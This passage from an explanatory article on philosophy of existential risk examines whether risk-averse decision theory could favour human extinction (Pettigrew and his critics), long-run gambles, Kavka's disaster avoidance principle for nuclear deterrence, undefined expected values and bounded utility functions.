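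If one unit is a year of extremely happy life, the long happy future is worth 10¹⁹ and the miserable one −10¹⁹. The middling future is worth 10¹¹, and extinction within a century is worth 10⁴ because people live through some mediocre years first. A donation to either charity changes the probability of extinction by one in 100,000 and the probabilities of the other futures in proportion.

By expected utility, reducing the risk of extinction gains about a billion years of very happy life. Risk weighting reverses the result even when the donor is only moderately risk-averse:

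| $k$ | Weight of the happy future | Weight of the miserable future | Better donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | Reduce extinction risk |
| 1.2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 8.3 million | Reduce extinction risk |
| 1.5 | 1 in 32 million | 1 in 6.7 million | Increase extinction risk |
| 2 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 5 million | Increase extinction risk |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but at $k=1.5$ it gets about a fifth as much weight. Someone with this attitude to risk would give up an even chance of seeing 100 birds to be certain of seeing 36, which doesn't sound extreme. The model's recommendation changes at a $k$ of about 1.4.

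Pettigrew expects many readers to take the result as a reason to reject the moral view he combined with risk aversion. He remains agnostic and doesn't conclude that anyone should support the second charity.

He finds that the result holds whatever the probability of extinction, but it depends heavily on how unlikely the happy future is. If the happy future had a 10% chance and the miserable one 0.1%, the ratio would be the same as before, but $k$ would have to be above 3 to favour extinction, which is more risk-averse than Buchak's rough limit. The result also depends on the chance of misery. If the miserable future had only one chance in a billion and the happy one kept its original probability, reducing extinction risk would be better even at $k=2$.

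The advice also depends on the values assigned to the possible futures. Pettigrew considers the idea that art, science and other achievements make a happy future better without making a miserable one worse. With his numbers, these achievements would have to make the happy future nearly three times as good to change the advice at $k=1.5$, and about nine times as good at $k=1.6$.

### Other ways to prevent misery

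*The Monist* published Pettigrew's argument in 2024, followed by a reply, *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*. In the reply, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) point out that someone who fears a miserable future can work directly against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. If a given effort would reduce the chance of misery by the same amount either way, replacing misery with a good or middling future is better than replacing it with extinction, at any level of risk aversion.

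In Pettigrew's model with $k=1.5$, the donation that promotes extinction is worth no more than reducing the chance of misery by one part in 170,000. A donor who could achieve a larger reduction directly, by opposing tyranny, should do that instead.

Trying to hasten extinction could also make misery more likely. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that everyone would agree to stop having children, so anyone who wanted to end humanity would probably need nuclear war, engineered disease, extreme climate change or dangerous AI. Any of these might leave survivors in a much worse world. By the same arithmetic, the attempt would do harm if it raised the chance of a long miserable future by more than one part in 170,000. Pettigrew's charity avoids this problem only because he stipulates that its methods are peaceful and painless.

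They also show that risk aversion can make an agent refuse to wait for a useful ability. Imagine two inhabited planets whose civilisations have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias and will otherwise both become dystopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. With $k=2$, a single planet's future is worth −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, so a risk-averse humanity would rather end its own civilisation. It could do so at once, or wait to see whether it develops a way to reach the other planet and prevent a civilisation there too, which has a 50% chance of happening.

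Ending now has a value of −2, because it leaves the other planet's gamble in place. Waiting has a value of −15.5, even though it might let humanity prevent that gamble, which it considers worse than nothing. Waiting halves the probability of a utopia on the other planet, from 70% to 35%, but cuts its weight under the theory by three quarters, from 49% to 12%. The probability of a dystopia also halves, from 30% to 15%, but its weight falls only from 51% to 28%. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this result is a good enough reason to reject the theory. Someone who adopts the theory, though, can't assume that keeping options open is always worthwhile.

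### Whose attitude to risk should count

Pettigrew has a second argument, which would apply even to donors who aren't risk-averse. He describes eight climbers roped together on a dangerous mountain. The leader must decide whether to continue without consulting the others. All eight agree on how good reaching the summit would be and how bad an injury would be, but three are more risk-averse and would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should descend. He infers that people whose choices risk harming others should give extra weight to the attitudes of the more risk-averse people they put at risk. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so he concludes that any donor should choose as if they were risk-averse.

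Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains the climbing case better. This duty also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, without first finding out how risk-averse the patient is. In Buchak's theory, a person's attitude to risk is their own judgement about how to pursue their goals, not part of what is good for them. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh question why, if that is so, it should guide other people's choices.

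The proposal is harder to apply when a choice affects who will exist. Suppose a parent can have a child now who will be cautious by temperament, with an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life. Or the parent can wait and have a different child, who will be bold and will certainly have a satisfactory life. If the parent has the cautious child, the proposal implies that they should have waited, because that child's attitude to risk favours the safe life. If the parent waits, it implies that they should have had the first child, because the bold child's attitude favours the gamble.

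Suppose a child will face the same gamble wherever they grow up, and growing up in a city makes children bolder and slightly less happy. Suppose also that the parent must judge each option by the risk attitudes of the people who would exist if the parent chose it. The parent might then have to move to the city because a bold child would mind the gamble less, even though the child's life would be slightly worse there however the gamble turned out.

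Mogensen finds a conflict between respecting people's attitudes to risk and producing the best outcome. Suppose two people each have a welfare of 5, and a coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other 0. If both have a $k$ of 2, the toss is worth 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 to each, so both would refuse it. But the toss raises their total welfare from 10 to 11 however the coin lands, so anyone who cares only about the total should toss the coin.

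Pettigrew combines the group's attitudes into one and applies it to total welfare, which means tossing the coin. He accepts that his method can overrule a unanimous preference, but replies that any sensible theory that values only total welfare would do the same. Mogensen objects that such a method can't be said to rest on respect for people's attitudes.

Respecting each person's attitude to risk requires knowing how good a gamble is for that person. Mogensen argues that a gamble has no such value for someone who might never exist, because that person has no level of welfare in some outcomes. Counting only people who are certain to exist would avoid the problem but make their attitudes almost irrelevant to the long-run future. He also tries valuing each possible population from its members' point of view and then weighting the populations by risk. In one of his examples, adding an extra person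 with a life worth living lowers the value of a gamble from 6.67 to 4.56.

These difficulties weaken the case for imposing risk aversion on every donor. They don't affect people who are risk-averse on their own account.

### Risk aversion over many choices

Some decision theorists, including Johanna Thoma, argue that risk aversion makes little practical difference because people face so many gambles in their lives. Good and bad luck average out over the whole series, so even a risk-averse agent should usually plan to take the option with the higher expected value.

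Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, tests this with a donor who can cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1% chance of curing 101. The gamble cures 1.01 people on average. With $k=2$, its risk-weighted value is 101 × 0.01² = 0.0101, so a donor who makes the choice once should cure one person. If the donor makes the choice often enough and plans the whole series in advance, the gamble becomes better.

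Wilkinson says the gamble becomes better than the certain option after 11 repetitions, but this looks like a mistake. By Buchak's formula, 11 gambles are worth about 1.1 cures, compared with 11 cures from the certain option. The gamble becomes better only after roughly 320,000 repetitions, or about 880 years at one choice a day. The correction helps Wilkinson's case, since he is defending the view that risk aversion can survive.

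He proves that for any continuous $r$, and any two options with different expected values, a long enough series makes the risk-weighted ranking agree with expected value. A long series of other independent gambles can have the same effect on a one-off choice. But for any fixed number of later choices, the two rankings still disagree if the stakes are high enough. Risk-averse agents can also disagree with expected value whenever two options have the same expected value, or when they choose near the end of their lives without being bound by an earlier plan.

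Existential gambles fall under these exceptions, as they also did in the long-run argument for expected utility. Wilkinson's theorems show that a risk-averse rule would make a real difference for such gambles, but not that the rule is correct.

### When the probabilities are only roughly known

Risk weighting still requires numbers. The philosopher Gregory Kavka considered what to do without them. A Cold War superpower could keep its nuclear weapons, with a small risk of nuclear war, or give them up, with a larger risk that its rival would dominate the world. Kavka notes in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* that nuclear retaliation might put enough fallout, ash and dust into the air to destroy the human race. Keeping the weapons was therefore a high-risk option.

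Nobody could put reliable figures on these dangers. Choosing the option with the best worst case would mean disarming even if war were extremely unlikely and domination almost certain. In 1980 Kavka proposed a different rule, the disaster avoidance principle: choose the option least likely to end in disaster. He assumed that war was less likely under deterrence than domination was after disarmament, and concluded that a utilitarian could permit deterrence.

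The rule is for cases where every option may end in disaster, and where people can say which disaster is worse and which is more likely but can't measure the difference reliably. The disasters also have to be of roughly the same order of magnitude. Simple arithmetic shows why. Let $p_W$ be the probability of war if the superpower keeps its weapons, and $p_D$ the probability of domination if it disarms. Let $L_W$ and $L_D$ be the losses from each. Keeping the weapons has the smaller expected loss when

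$$\frac{L_W}{L_D} < \frac{p_D}{p_W}$$

Suppose deterrence carries a 2% risk of war and disarming carries a 10% risk of domination. Deterrence is better if war is less than five times as bad as domination. If war means extinction and domination would permanently destroy 30% of the future's value, war is about 3.3 times as bad, so Kavka's rule gives the right answer. If domination would make the world 30% worse for only 30 years of a million-year future, extinction is about 110,000 times as bad. The rule still recommends deterrence, but the expected loss from deterrence is about 22,000 times that from disarming.

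The superpower needs only good reason to think that one ratio is larger than the other, not exact figures. If the two risks are nearly equal, even a small difference between the disasters can reverse the answer. The rule is also unreliable when both risks are tiny, because people can rarely tell which is smaller.

Repeated choices cause another problem. Suppose deterrence carries a 1% risk of war each year, and disarming carries a single 40% risk of domination. A government that compares the risks for the coming year will keep its weapons every time, but over a century the chance of at least one war is about 63%. The rule has to compare whole policies, which is harder when nobody knows how long the rivalry will last.

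Kavka's principle resembles Maxipok, but it is meant for people who can't estimate the sizes of the losses.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

Even when probabilities are exact, very large stakes are a problem for every theory. Beckstead and Thomas's argument leaves a choice between chasing tiny chances of enormous gains (recklessness) and refusing enormous gains to avoid tiny risks (timidity). Buchak's kind of risk aversion doesn't prevent recklessness on its own. With $k=2$, a one-in-a-million chance counts as one in a trillion, so a prize more than a trillion times as good as the safe prospect is still worth the gamble.

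The remaining option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone bargaining with the devil could then approve of every small trade and still think the last gamble worse than the first. But whichever gamble they held, they would prefer another one, so they couldn't use the theory to decide where to stop.

Expected utility can also fail to give any answer. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, explains this with the Pasadena game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss $n$, the player gains $2^n/n$ when $n$ is odd and loses that amount when $n$ is even. Multiplying each result by its probability gives

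$$1-\tfrac12+\tfrac13-\tfrac14+\cdots$$

The sum of the terms in this order approaches 0.69. Repeatedly taking one positive term and then two negative ones gives 0.35. Other orders can produce any total, so the game has no expected value.

Wilkinson argues that the expected value of humanity's future may be undefined. Life might spread to places so far apart that the expansion of the universe prevents a disaster in one from reaching the others. If the settlements multiply at least as fast as they die out, enormous futures are unlikely, but not unlikely enough to keep the expected value finite. Suppose that a future at least a hundred times as large is only ten times less likely. Each hundredfold step then adds about ten times as much to the expected value as the step before. The good futures add up to infinity and the bad ones to minus infinity, and the sum of the two is undefined.

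The model is speculative, and civilisation may well be unable to grow indefinitely, but Wilkinson argues that nobody knows this for certain. If the model has any probability above zero, the expected value of the whole future is undefined, however sensible the other models are. $V_R$ and $V_S$ are then undefined too, so the break-even formula can't be used. Expected value can't even rank two breakfast cereals that would have exactly the same effect on the future.

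He shows that a stronger version of expected value theory can handle his model. This version compares two options by ignoring the same small share of probability at each end, best and worst, calculating the difference between the options from the rest, and taking the limit as the ignored share shrinks to zero. Two identical options are then equally good, and saving a child's life is better than not saving it if all else is equal.

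But this theory is extremely reckless. It implies that if the long-run future is more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the chance of reaching it is better than any finite benefit to people now alive. No amount of wealth or extra years of life for them could justify even a one-in-a-trillion increase in extinction risk. A high-risk option could be worth taking only if it also made the long-run future better, or more likely to be good. If the long-run future is more likely to be bad than good, any increase in the chance of extinction is better than any finite benefit.

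### What a limit on utility would cost

Wilkinson also considers a utility function that flattens for very good and very bad futures, so that extreme outcomes contribute less. A function that flattens slowly works for some models but not for others with more extreme possibilities. If utility has a ceiling and a floor, every expected utility is defined, because an average must lie between them. Risk weighting alone wouldn't solve the problem, since a risk-averse $r$ gives the worst futures more weight, and their total would still be infinitely bad.

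For example, let extinction be worth 0 and let a future containing $v$ units of value have a utility of

$$u(v)=\frac{v}{v+100}$$

Utility approaches 1 as $v$ grows but never reaches it. A safe future with a value of 100 has a utility of 0.5, so no gain justifies more than a 50% risk of extinction. Doubling the value to 200 raises the utility to 0.667 and justifies a risk of up to 25%, compared with 50% if utility were proportional to value.

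A bounded utility function makes the agent timid. If the safe future had a value of 99,900, its utility would be 0.999, and the agent would refuse a 0.2% risk of extinction even for a future with a trillion times as many equally happy people. That may be reasonable for someone who thinks there is a limit to how good a future can be, as MacAskill and Assadi suggest there might be, but it is harder to accept for someone who thinks each happy life adds the same amount of value.

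A floor on utility leads to the opposite mistake. Suppose the same curve applied to bad futures, and the world were already at −0.999. Multiplying its suffering a trillionfold would lower its utility by less than 0.001. An expected utility maximiser would therefore accept a 99.8% chance of that extra suffering for a 0.2% chance of extinction, which would end the suffering.

A limit also makes the acceptable risk depend on things the choice can't affect. Suppose astronomers discover a distant civilisation with a value of 900, which will survive whatever happens on Earth. If the agent counts that value too, extinction on Earth leaves a total of 900, refusing the gamble leaves 1,000, and winning it leaves 1,100. The break-even risk for doubling the value of Earth's future rises from 25% to 45%, although the gamble offers and endangers the same lives as before.
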